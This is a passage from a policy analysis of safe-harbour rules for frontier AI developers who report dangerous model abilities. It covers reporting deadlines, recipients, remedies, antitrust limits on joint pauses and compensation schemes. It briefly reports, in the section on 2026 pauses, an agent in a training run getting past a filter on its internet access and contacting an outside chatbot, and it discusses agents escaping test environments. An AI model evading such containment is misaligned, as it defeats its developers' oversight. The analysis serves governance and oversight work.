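A disclosure deadline depends on when the countdown starts. Suppose a tester at the water-plant developer sees the result on 1 June, colleagues confirm it on 8 June and executives accept it on 20 June. A 72-hour deadline would fall on 4, 11 or 23 June, depending on which of these events started the countdown. Under the FRONTIER Act, it starts when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. That would probably be 8 June, or 1 June if the first result was clear. If the countdown started only when the company reached a formal conclusion, executives could control the deadline.

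Developers may need more time to report test results than incidents. If an agent has broken into another company's systems, that company needs to know at once, even if the developer can't yet explain what happened. A surprising test result can come from a faulty test, and repeating the test may take several days. A safe harbour could allow 72 hours to report an incident and a week or two to report a newly discovered ability, with a shorter limit if someone might exploit it sooner.

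Moran's bill usefully combines speed with detail by accepting an incomplete first report and requiring the developer to send more as it learns more, including what it is doing to reduce the risk. A safe harbour could protect the developer from the first report onwards, but withdraw that protection if the later reports never came. A developer that reports late should lose part of its protection for each week of delay, rather than all of it at once. Otherwise, a developer that missed the deadline by a day would have no reason to come forward.

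### Who should receive the report

If a developer finds that its model can attack the control software used by water utilities, the utilities need to know that the software is vulnerable, and rival developers need to know which ability to test for in their own models. Neither group needs the developer's full method, which could help an attacker. A regulator can give each group the information it needs only if the law allows the regulator to share what the developer disclosed.

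California's law allows too little sharing of incident reports. Cal OES can share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. But LawAI points out that it cannot share them with other developers exposed to the same failure, and the public receives only a yearly summary. LawAI wants Cal OES to be able to send those developers confidential alerts and to publish anonymised findings quickly when necessary. An alert could describe the danger without revealing how anyone found it.

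The federal bills send reports to more officials. Moran's bill would give the Department of Commerce 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about a report involving an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The department could also use the information to prevent harm, which should allow it to warn the utilities. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and could also sue the developer for violating the reporting rules. The bill limits access to people who need the information. It explicitly exempts outside evaluators' reports from freedom of information requests, but not incident reports, so a developer would have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, to keep those confidential.

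Developers could also warn each other directly. The House's earlier draft would have extended the 2015 cyber information-sharing law until 2035, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Direct warnings are faster, but a developer might leave out a rival, and the government might never hear of the danger. A safe harbour should therefore require developers to report to the regulator even when they have already warned others.

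Publishing a warning immediately would inform attackers as well as injured people, and fewer developers would volunteer warnings if doing so invited lawsuits. When nobody has yet misused a dangerous ability, it is probably better for safe harbour to require a confidential report first and publication once the danger has passed. Delay is harder to justify after an attack, because the victims need to protect themselves and may have claims to pursue.

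A developer that operates in several places may have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the European AI Office, and protection from one of them may not bind the others. The EU can share some of the information it receives with American authorities, so a drafter should specify whether protection still applies when a report reaches them that way. The FRONTIER Act would simplify reporting within the United States by preventing states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. A state might still be able to offer a safe harbour, because companies would be free to decline it. To avoid a second filing, the state could accept the developer's report to the Department of Commerce as satisfying its own disclosure condition.

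## Making protection depend on acting on the warning

A rule that rewards disclosure alone would let the water-plant developer disclose its memo and go on selling the model unchanged. A legislature can prevent this by letting a developer keep its protection only if it also deals with the danger it reported. American regulators of consumer products, cars and airlines have all tried to link reporting to repairs, with mixed results.

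### Fast recalls

When a company reports a possible defect to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), CPSC staff may make a preliminary determination that the product is defective and creates a substantial hazard. Companies would rather avoid this determination, partly because injured customers might cite it in a lawsuit. Under the Fast Track programme, which CPSC's *Recall Handbook* dates to August 1995, staff do not make one if the company immediately stops selling the product and recalls it from consumers.

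The company must be ready to carry out its plan within 20 working days, according to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*. An archived 2018 CPSC page counts this period from the company's initial report. A company that discovers its kettle handles can melt, for example, must offer a full refund or a fully tested replacement or repair, and the commission must approve the remedy. The company must also announce the recall jointly with the commission, write to its distributors and retailers, and arrange for customers to return their kettles.

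Fast Track rewards companies only for a quick remedy, not for disclosure, because the law already requires them to report. Under CPSC guidance, a company must report a possible hazard even if nobody has been hurt, and it normally has no more than 10 working days to investigate first. The reward for a quick remedy is small, since injured customers can still sue and the commission can still penalise a company for reporting late. An AI regulator could offer something similar without taking much away from the people a model might injure.

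According to Product Safety Letter, a trade publication, the commission reported that 95% of Fast Track recalls in fiscal 2011 began within 20 days. That figure is old, and Fast Track may mainly attract companies with simple problems. The newsletter also says that refunds tend to be approved faster than repairs because they need no technical review. A short deadline may push companies towards the simplest remedy. An AI developer might switch off an ability instead of learning to control it, which could be a sensible first step.

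Starting a recall does not remove the product from people's homes. At a workshop in 2017, commission staff estimated that consumers had returned or fixed only about 6% of the recalled products they owned. Many never hear about a recall, and others decide that a cheap product isn't worth the trouble. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can do much better, because it can change every customer's access at once. But a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies, so its remedy would have to be mostly warnings and help for the people at risk.

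The commission's staff also did not follow its steps for ranking new cases by the risk to consumers, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found. An AI regulator would need to rank reports well, since a developer may send a trivial report and an alarming one in the same week.

### Early warnings that nobody followed up

In 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres caused many deaths, Congress passed the TREAD Act. It requires carmakers to regularly send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, so that the agency can spot defects early. It also set a prison sentence of up to 15 years for deliberately misleading the agency about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. People can escape that penalty if they did not know their violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury, and they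 correct the false or missing report within a reasonable time.

The protection therefore requires correcting the report but not repairing the car. Carmakers have a separate duty to recall vehicles with safety defects, but that duty helps drivers only if the carmaker admits the defect or the agency finds it.

General Motors (GM) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) both missed chances to act on early warnings. The ignition switch in several GM models could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM engineers knew about the problem by 2005, but the company dropped proposals to fix it, partly because of the cost. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch for new cars, but the older cars stayed on the road. The engineer also kept the same part number for the new switch, which later confused GM's own investigators.

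NHTSA also had warnings. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open in some of these cars, but the agency decided against it. A Wisconsin police report from the same year linked the switch to the airbag failure in a fatal crash, and NHTSA had a copy. GM began its recall only in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later criticised how NHTSA had collected and analysed its early-warning data.

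More data would probably not have helped, since the agency already had the police report. An AI law should therefore set a deadline for the regulator as well as the developer. The regulator might have ten days to reply to a report and say whether the developer's first response is acceptable. A developer should also lose its protection if it copies GM's quiet redesign, as the water-plant developer would if it fixed the next version of its model and left the old one on sale.

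### The aircraft that kept flying

The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme explicitly requires airlines to fix violations in return for leniency. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency learns of it from another source. It must also stop the violation immediately and develop a lasting fix that satisfies the FAA. The FAA then closes the case with a letter instead of a penalty.

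In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed compulsory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The programme required the airline to ground those aircraft or inspect them before they flew again. Instead, according to the FAA, Southwest flew them on another 1,451 flights between 15 and 23 March. Inspections found cracks in six of the aircraft.

The FAA inspector responsible for Southwest's maintenance knew about the missed inspections and let the aircraft fly. Two of his colleagues objected, and the case reached Congress in 2008. The FAA then proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the following year. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's relationship with the airline had become too close, and recommended that a second official review each disclosure before the agency accepted it.

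This danger would be greater for a frontier AI regulator, which would deal with the same few companies every week and might hire from them. Southwest's condition was clear, and anyone could have checked whether a particular aircraft had flown, but an AI developer's promise to "strengthen safeguards" would be much harder to check. The law should make the developer name the change, the model versions it covers and the date it took effect. Someone outside the regulator's team that deals with the developer should then confirm that the change was made.

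### Whether a repair can become evidence

A developer may hesitate to fix a problem if the fix could be used as evidence against it. In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a product defect. If the water-plant developer blocked the dangerous ability the day after an attack, the residents could not use the block to prove that the model had been unsafe. They could still use it for another purpose, such as showing that a block was possible if the developer denied it.

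The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit, so it does not cover a response to an early warning. Suppose the developer blocked the ability for new customers on 10 June, and an existing customer attacked the plant on 20 June. The residents could use the partial block to show that the developer knew of the danger and left existing customers with access. Many federal courts also admit evidence of the investigation that led to a repair, because they read the rule as covering only the repair.

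State courts have their own rules. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court allowed evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases. It doubted that a large manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and invite more lawsuits, just to keep a repair out of evidence. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer with millions of customers, so a stronger rule excluding such evidence might do little to change its behaviour.

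A legislature could still extend the rule to steps a developer took promptly after reporting a warning. The residents could not then cite the partial block as an admission. But if the developer cited the block in court as evidence of its care, the residents should be allowed to point out which customers it had left out.

### What acting could mean for an AI developer

A kettle maker can offer a refund, but an AI developer has several possible responses to a warning. The table applies them to the water-plant memo.

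| Response | What it would achieve | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the ability to vetted customers | Security firms could still use it to find weaknesses | An attacker might pose as a security firm or steal its account |
| Add safeguards, such as a filter on requests | Other uses of the model could continue | Users might find ways around the filter |
| Withdraw the model | Nobody could use it through the developer's service | Copies outside the developer's control would still work |
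| Pause training | The next model would not gain more of the ability for now | The model already on sale would be just as dangerous |
| Warn utilities and rival developers | Utilities could repair their software, and rivals could test their models | The developer's own model would still have the ability |

Different dangers need different responses. A pause in training would do little for the residents in the water-plant case, but it could be right when an agent escapes from a test, since no customer's access is involved. The law should therefore require a result and let the developer propose how to reach it. In the water-plant case, the result might be that an ordinary customer can no longer use the model to break into the type of control software the plant uses.

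The developer will often need to act before it understands the problem. Fast Track handles this by separating the immediate halt in sales from the final remedy, and the EPA allows time for correction after disclosure. If the developer's staff confirmed the test result on 8 June, a safe harbour could require an interim restriction by 10 June, even though nobody yet knew why the earlier tests had missed the ability. The developer might then have until early July to install a lasting safeguard and have outsiders test it.

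Interim steps also cost money. Suppose nine out of ten alarming results are faulty, and withdrawing a model for a week costs $30 million. A developer that had to withdraw the model after every alarm would waste an average of $27 million per alarm, and could avoid most of that by testing less. A temporary filter costing $1 million would waste an average of only $0.9 million. The law should require the cheapest step that substantially reduces the danger while the developer investigates, and require withdrawal only when the possible harm is severe and nothing less would work. It should also let the developer lift the restriction if the result proves false, provided the developer explains why to the regulator.

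### Who decides whether the response is enough

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with the most detailed answer, would give much of this decision to licensed outside evaluators. They would assess the largest developers at least every six months and recommend corrective action. A developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the evaluator would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was adequate. The developer would have to send the opinion to the Department of Commerce within 30 days of receiving the assessment. The process would be shortened to 21 days when new information overturned an earlier favourable finding.

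The bill would penalise a developer for failing to reply or for misrepresenting its response, but it does not clearly penalise one that openly rejects a recommendation. The department's regulations might add a duty to act on recommendations, because the bill requires it to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A large developer would also have to follow its own published safety framework. Otherwise, the main consequence of refusing would be that the department receives an unfavourable opinion.

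Evaluators would have a strong reason to report problems. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Evaluators might protect themselves by recommending too many fixes, which would make the important ones easier to miss.

The bill's test of adequacy is weak for a safe harbour, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk after the developer's precautions. Suppose a model brings its users $2 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, so the model passes easily, even if the developer could remove the danger with a filter costing $1 million. A better test would be whether any further precaution would prevent more harm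 than it cost. Courts already reason this way in many negligence cases.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would usually have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order would have to describe any corrective action that could end the danger. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. The chance to fix the problem resembles Fast Track, since a developer that acts in time avoids the official measure.

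This power might come too late to address the danger in the water-plant memo, which may be serious without being imminent. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps earlier. The bill's text may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Representative Obernolte.

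A safe harbour could provide one of those earlier tools. The developer would choose its first response, because it knows the model best and can act within hours. An outside evaluator would then repeat the original test and try to get around the new safeguard. If the safeguard failed, the regulator would set a new deadline, and the developer would have to meet it to keep its protection. That way, the developer would not lose protection just because an honest first attempt had failed.

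### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, although no safe harbour rewarded them for it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, and slowed other development, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

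On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations in July and announced in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

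Like Anthropic's search of its past test runs, these pauses came while the public was watching, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do with a memo that no outsider had seen. Both companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run, so the earlier safeguards had evidently not closed every route out. The incident may have involved a different weakness, and OpenAI did catch it.

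A pause should count as action under a safe harbour only if the developer writes down at the start what condition will end it. After an agent escapes its environment, the condition might be that outside testers fail to get an agent out of the repaired one. A fixed period, such as two weeks, would not show that the repair worked. Independent evaluators working inside the company could check whether the condition has been met. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators, and Holland & Knight points out that admitting them does not require competitors to coordinate.

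### When acting alone is costly

Suppose two of a developer's rivals sell models with the same water-plant ability. If the developer removes the ability from its own model, an attacker can switch to a rival's, and so can security firms that used the ability lawfully. The developer loses customers, and the residents are only slightly safer. The loss may be bearable for a narrow ability, but it could be enormous for a developer that stops training new models altogether.

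*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a company pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving everyone time to deliberate. It also recalls the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead argues that companies have a strong incentive to fix their own models because customers will not buy a dangerous product. His argument is plausible for dangers to customers, but the people drinking the town's water are not the developer's customers.

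Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing to act together, but the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements without this weighing, including bare agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output. Customers who sued and won could collect triple damages.

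Good intentions may not protect a company in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks courts might be more generous where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing that in court.

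The legal risk grows as a pause becomes more credible. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge in court, but companies have little reason to trust that the others will pause. Firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating would create that trust, but would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. A middle option, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend but still lets one company's failed test restrict another's output.

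Some lawyers see less of a problem. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues in the Clubic report that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful as part of a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies described their plan badly and could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

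A court may have to decide whether rival AI companies can lawfully agree to slow development. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They allege that the companies reduced the value of paid subscriptions by agreeing to slow development. The plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow for safety, but object to rival companies arranging it privately.

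### Existing protection for joint work

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits antitrust liability for some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of their agreement, anyone who sues them successfully can generally recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. The Act could protect developers who build a shared test for the water-plant ability. But it excludes most agreements that restrict what the participants sell, so it would not cover a promise to withdraw their models until the models passed the test.

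A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that develop technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. A standards body could therefore publish a test for dangerous abilities with limited legal risk, but the amendment would not protect a developer that used the body's meetings to arrange release dates with its rivals.

Sharing information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to pause. In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could usually exchange technical details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for AI safety, but adds that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace or timing of releases. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, though private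 plaintiffs could still sue after a favourable answer.

Companies have had little other official guidance. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a blog post by aicentral that criticises the companies' cooperation, notes that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, used its comments to ask for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

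An article in Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often name their own lawyers' caution as a central reason for not collaborating more. They said this off the record, so it is hard to check. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver for such talks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

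### An exemption for agreed delays

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would create an antitrust safe harbour. Companies could share information or help each other to reduce certain AI security risks, including cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of control over a model. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's training, testing, release or use. They would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction before an agreed delay began.

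The protection is an affirmative defence, so companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was their exclusive purpose, with any other motives playing no more than an insubstantial part. A developer that was short of computing power when it agreed to a pause might struggle to prove this. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase AI security risks overall, for example by delaying a tool that utilities needed to defend themselves.

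The bill has gaps that a drafter should close. It sets no time limit on a delay and does not require an evaluator to confirm the danger. The Justice Department would not have to approve the notice, and the public could not see it. The bill expressly denies protection for price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but only in the clause on sharing information and assistance. The clause on agreed delays has no such list, so a court would have to rely on the exclusive-purpose test to deny protection to a delay that two large developers designed to hold back a third.

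Opponents fear that kind of abuse. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. Both objections have merit, although Gomez's company competes with the ones that would benefit. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) describes an attempt to pass an exemption through must-pass defence legislation. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published a debate on it.

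The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on reducing emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic. AI developers could do the same by agreeing on a safeguard and promising not to exceed it. An exemption should therefore protect agreements that set a minimum level of safety, never a maximum. It should also expire after a short period, perhaps 30 days, unless an independent evaluator confirms that the danger remains. Smaller developers should be able to join these agreements on the same terms.

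The developers in the water-plant memo example may not need an agreement. Felstead observes that a statute requiring companies to stop when their models crossed a defined threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A regulator that received the memo could test the rivals' models for the same ability and order each developer with an affected model to restrict it by the same date. The first developer would then lose fewer customers by acting, because its rivals would soon have to do the same. Companies that want to slow development before anyone has identified a specific danger, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September, would still need either an exemption or a law that applied to all of them.

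## Excluding abuse and testing the finished rule

A developer can report a danger on time, repair its model and still abuse a safe harbour. For example, it may wait until a journalist is about to publish, or leave the worst test result out of its report. A drafter can exclude such conduct, but honest developers will wonder whether the exclusion covers them. A developer that sees a 30% chance that a court will later deny it protection will value that protection about 30% less when deciding whether to report. Exclusions should therefore depend on facts that the developer knows on the day it reports.

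### How developers could abuse the rule

A developer could hide a danger for months and report it the evening before a newspaper reveals it. To prevent this, the drafter can deny protection if the developer knew that someone outside the company had already found the danger. Some developers that report late will then falsely claim they didn't know. A broader exclusion, like the EPA's for violations it was about to find anyway, catches more of them. But it also leaves a developer that hears a rumour with little reason to come forward, and the regulator loses details that only the developer has.

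Developers can also report promptly but leave information out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a federal framework, proposed by OpenAI in June 2026, that would let developers redact their public safety reports to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. The framework's annual audit would not catch improper redactions, because it would test only whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. Khan suggests filing a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator. A safe harbour could require this and let auditors inspect the underlying test logs, though some developers would stay silent for fear of leaks. The rule should also let developers correct honest mistakes, or they will delay the first report until their lawyers have checked every line.

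Too many trivial reports can bury a serious one. A vague reporting trigger makes this worse, and a precise one is hard to write. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition. The rule could require developers to group similar findings and rank them by possible harm, and could revoke protection if a developer knowingly hid a severe danger among minor ones. Ranking would make the regulator miss some faint signals, since an engineer may not bother to rank an odd result that would matter only if a rival had seen it too. A short form for near misses, with no ranking, would capture some of these.

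A company might report the same problem every year and never solve it. To prevent this, the EPA refuses leniency for recent repeats. The same rule for AI would give a developer whose repair had failed a reason to hide the failure when others believed the danger was gone. It would be better to let the regulator fine the developer for the repeat but still keep the new report out of court. The exclusion for repeats should apply only to dangers with the same cause, because "similar dangers" could include every hacking ability a developer finds.

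Some companies will write documents mainly to qualify for the safe harbour. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that AI rules should encourage companies to genuinely engage with new risks rather than superficially follow set procedures. Auditors can tell the difference only if they see more than the documents. Brundage and colleagues would give them access to governance records and staff interviews, so an auditor who read that executives had "reviewed" a warning could ask the engineer what changed afterwards. But engineers who expect an auditor to read their messages may write fewer of them. The law could reduce this risk by barring auditors from passing on messages unless they show deception or an uncorrected danger.

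Developers might also look for a lenient auditor. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms and a supervisory body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If an auditor lost its accreditation, developers that had relied on it in good faith should keep their protection for past reports and have a few months to find another auditor. Otherwise, developers would hesitate to report through an auditor under investigation.

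Standards can also fall behind the technology. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that assumed a model had no internet access would lapse on the day the developer connected the model. The standards themselves could expire after a year. But a developer that found something alarming the week after a standard expired might stay silent because it didn't know whether it was protected, so protection for reporting should not depend on holding a current certificate.

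The drafter must also decide who has to prove what. The developer holds the records, so it should have to prove when it learned of the danger, when it reported it and what it did about it. Anyone who accuses the developer of deception should have to prove the deception. If the developer had to prove that it had hidden nothing, its lawyers would probably advise against reporting.

### Who pays the people who are hurt

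If a safe harbour bars the residents from suing, they bear the cost of the water-plant attack unless someone else pays. The simplest solution is to leave ordinary liability in place and protect the developer only from fines and punitive damages. That needs no new fund, but residents must still trace the attack to the model and prove the developer was careless, and the developer may be unable to pay.

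Compulsory insurance would help with the last of these problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI losses seen so far. But insurers are adding exclusions for AI, and catastrophic losses are much harder to cover. Weil and Arnold argued that insurance also depends on companies facing real liability.

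Insurance can make companies more secretive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer to limit liability with lawyers rather than safety engineers, and that companies then hide investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper reports evidence of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same in AI. A law that made insurance compulsory should therefore stop insurers from cancelling a policy or refusing a claim because the developer reported a danger. Insurers could still charge more if the developer failed to fix the danger.

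Three American schemes limit lawsuits and give injured people another source of money. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program covers routine vaccines, and the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program covers vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs both vaccine programmes. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) and a 2025 HRSA presentation.

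| | Nuclear accidents | Routine vaccines | Emergency vaccines and drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Reactor owners, through $500 million of insurance per site and then up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors | Vaccine buyers and makers, through a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease prevented | Taxpayers, through money that Congress approves each year |
| What the injured must show | That the accident caused their loss; after a severe release, owners must waive most legal defences | A listed injury within a listed time, or proof that the vaccine caused the injury | A serious physical injury caused by the product, usually with no list to rely on |
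| Limits | About $16.3 billion per accident, including a surcharge; Congress decides on anything more | $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death; no overall cap for an injury | Generally lower than for routine vaccines; 74% of payments were under $10,000 |
| Record | About $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979; no accident has exhausted the first layer | 13,310 claims compensated and 13,360 dismissed by August 2026; awards of $5.02 billion | 95 of 6,827 decided claims over COVID-19 vaccines found eligible by March 2026 |

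The nuclear scheme made its first payments quickly after Three Mile Island, when insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The last of the litigation did not end until 2003.

No American accident has tested the scheme's upper layer. The Congressional Research Service compares the scheme's limit with the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors and, according to media reports, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

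An AI version would have far fewer contributors, since Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each paid $158 million, they would raise $790 million. To match the reactor owners' $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. A pool would at least give developers a financial reason to warn each other, because each would help pay for its rivals' disasters.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be strictly liable for defined catastrophes, up to a cap. Injured people could not claim from anyone else. The paper argues that a cap need not weaken the incentive to be careful, because a company can never pay more than it has. It proposes a cap well above what the company could be expected to pay. The argument fails if the cap is too low. With a cap of $16 billion, a developer that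 could afford to pay $50 billion would save $34 billion in a large enough disaster.

The nuclear cap also does not reward disclosure, because reactor owners have it whether or not they report problems early. The Act's rules for contractors who run Department of Energy sites are a better model for a safe harbour. The government covers the damages those contractors owe the public, but it can still fine most of them for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules can face criminal penalties. An AI law could similarly guarantee compensation in every case and reduce fines only for developers that reported and acted.

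The routine vaccine programme makes claims easier to prove because people do not have to show that a manufacturer was careless. It also usually pays their lawyers, even if they lose. Claims still take two to three years on average. About 60% of compensation comes through settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of payments does not measure how much harm vaccines do.

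Careful and careless manufacturers pay the same vaccine tax per dose. An AI fund could restore some of the incentive to be careful by paying the residents first and then recovering the money from a developer that had hidden or ignored the danger. Deciding who qualifies would be harder than for vaccines, because patients usually know which vaccine they received, but the residents may never learn that an attacker used AI.

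The emergency programme shows what can happen to injured people when a legislature gives companies immunity. KFF explains that government staff decide claims without a hearing, claimants cannot appeal to a court, and the programme does not pay their lawyers. The programme found only 1.4% of decided COVID-19 vaccine claims eligible. Many claims may have been weak, so that figure does not prove that the programme is unfair. But the programme has a large backlog, and KFF notes that it was designed for smaller emergencies than a pandemic. If a drafter replaces lawsuits with a fund, the law should specify the fund's income, staff and appeals before the immunity begins. Even an established scheme can change with the government. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised in 2025 to overhaul the routine vaccine programme, and Aboulenein's *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*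 describes a further initiative.

### A specimen rule

The rule below is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed or adopted it. It leaves claims for compensation intact because there is no fund to replace them. A real statute would need more definitions.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer has evidence from which a reasonable developer would believe that its model could cause, or help someone cause, death, serious injury or major disruption of an essential service. Nobody need have been hurt. |
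| Recipient | The developer reports in confidence to the AI regulator. The regulator must reply within ten days and may warn people at risk and other developers. |
| Deadline | The developer must report within seven days of an employee or contractor first having the evidence, or within 72 hours if it knows that someone is exploiting the danger. |
| Duty to act | By the same deadline, the developer must substantially reduce the danger in every version of the model it controls. Within 30 days of the report, an independent tester must confirm a lasting remedy, unless the regulator allows more time. |
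| Protection | The regulator may not fine the developer for a violation that the report reveals. Courts may not award punitive damages over the reported danger. Nobody may use the report as evidence against the developer. Injured people may still claim compensation and obtain the developer's original records. |
| Exclusions | The developer has no protection if it deliberately or recklessly created the danger or broke the law, if it knowingly misled the regulator, or if it knew before reporting that a regulator, victim or journalist had already found the danger. The regulator may still fine it for a danger with the same cause as one it certified as fixed in the previous two years. |
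| Loss of protection | The developer must pay a tenth of the fine for each week that its report is late. If it fails in its duty to act, it loses all protection. |
| Proof | The developer must prove that it reported and acted in time. The regulator or the injured person must prove that an exclusion applies. |
| Expiry | The rule lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Reports made before then stay protected. |

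### Three companies under the rule

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented developers. Each sells a model that can break into water-plant software, and each faces a fine for accidentally omitting a test that the law required before release. On 1 June an engineer at each company sees a result that reveals the danger. In each case, an attacker uses the model and 30 residents fall ill.

Alder repeats the test, withdraws its model on 3 June and reports on 4 June. It doesn't know that an attacker used the model on 2 June. On 25 June an outside tester confirms that a repaired version is safe to sell. Birch also reports on 4 June but keeps selling its model unchanged, and the attack comes on 20 June.

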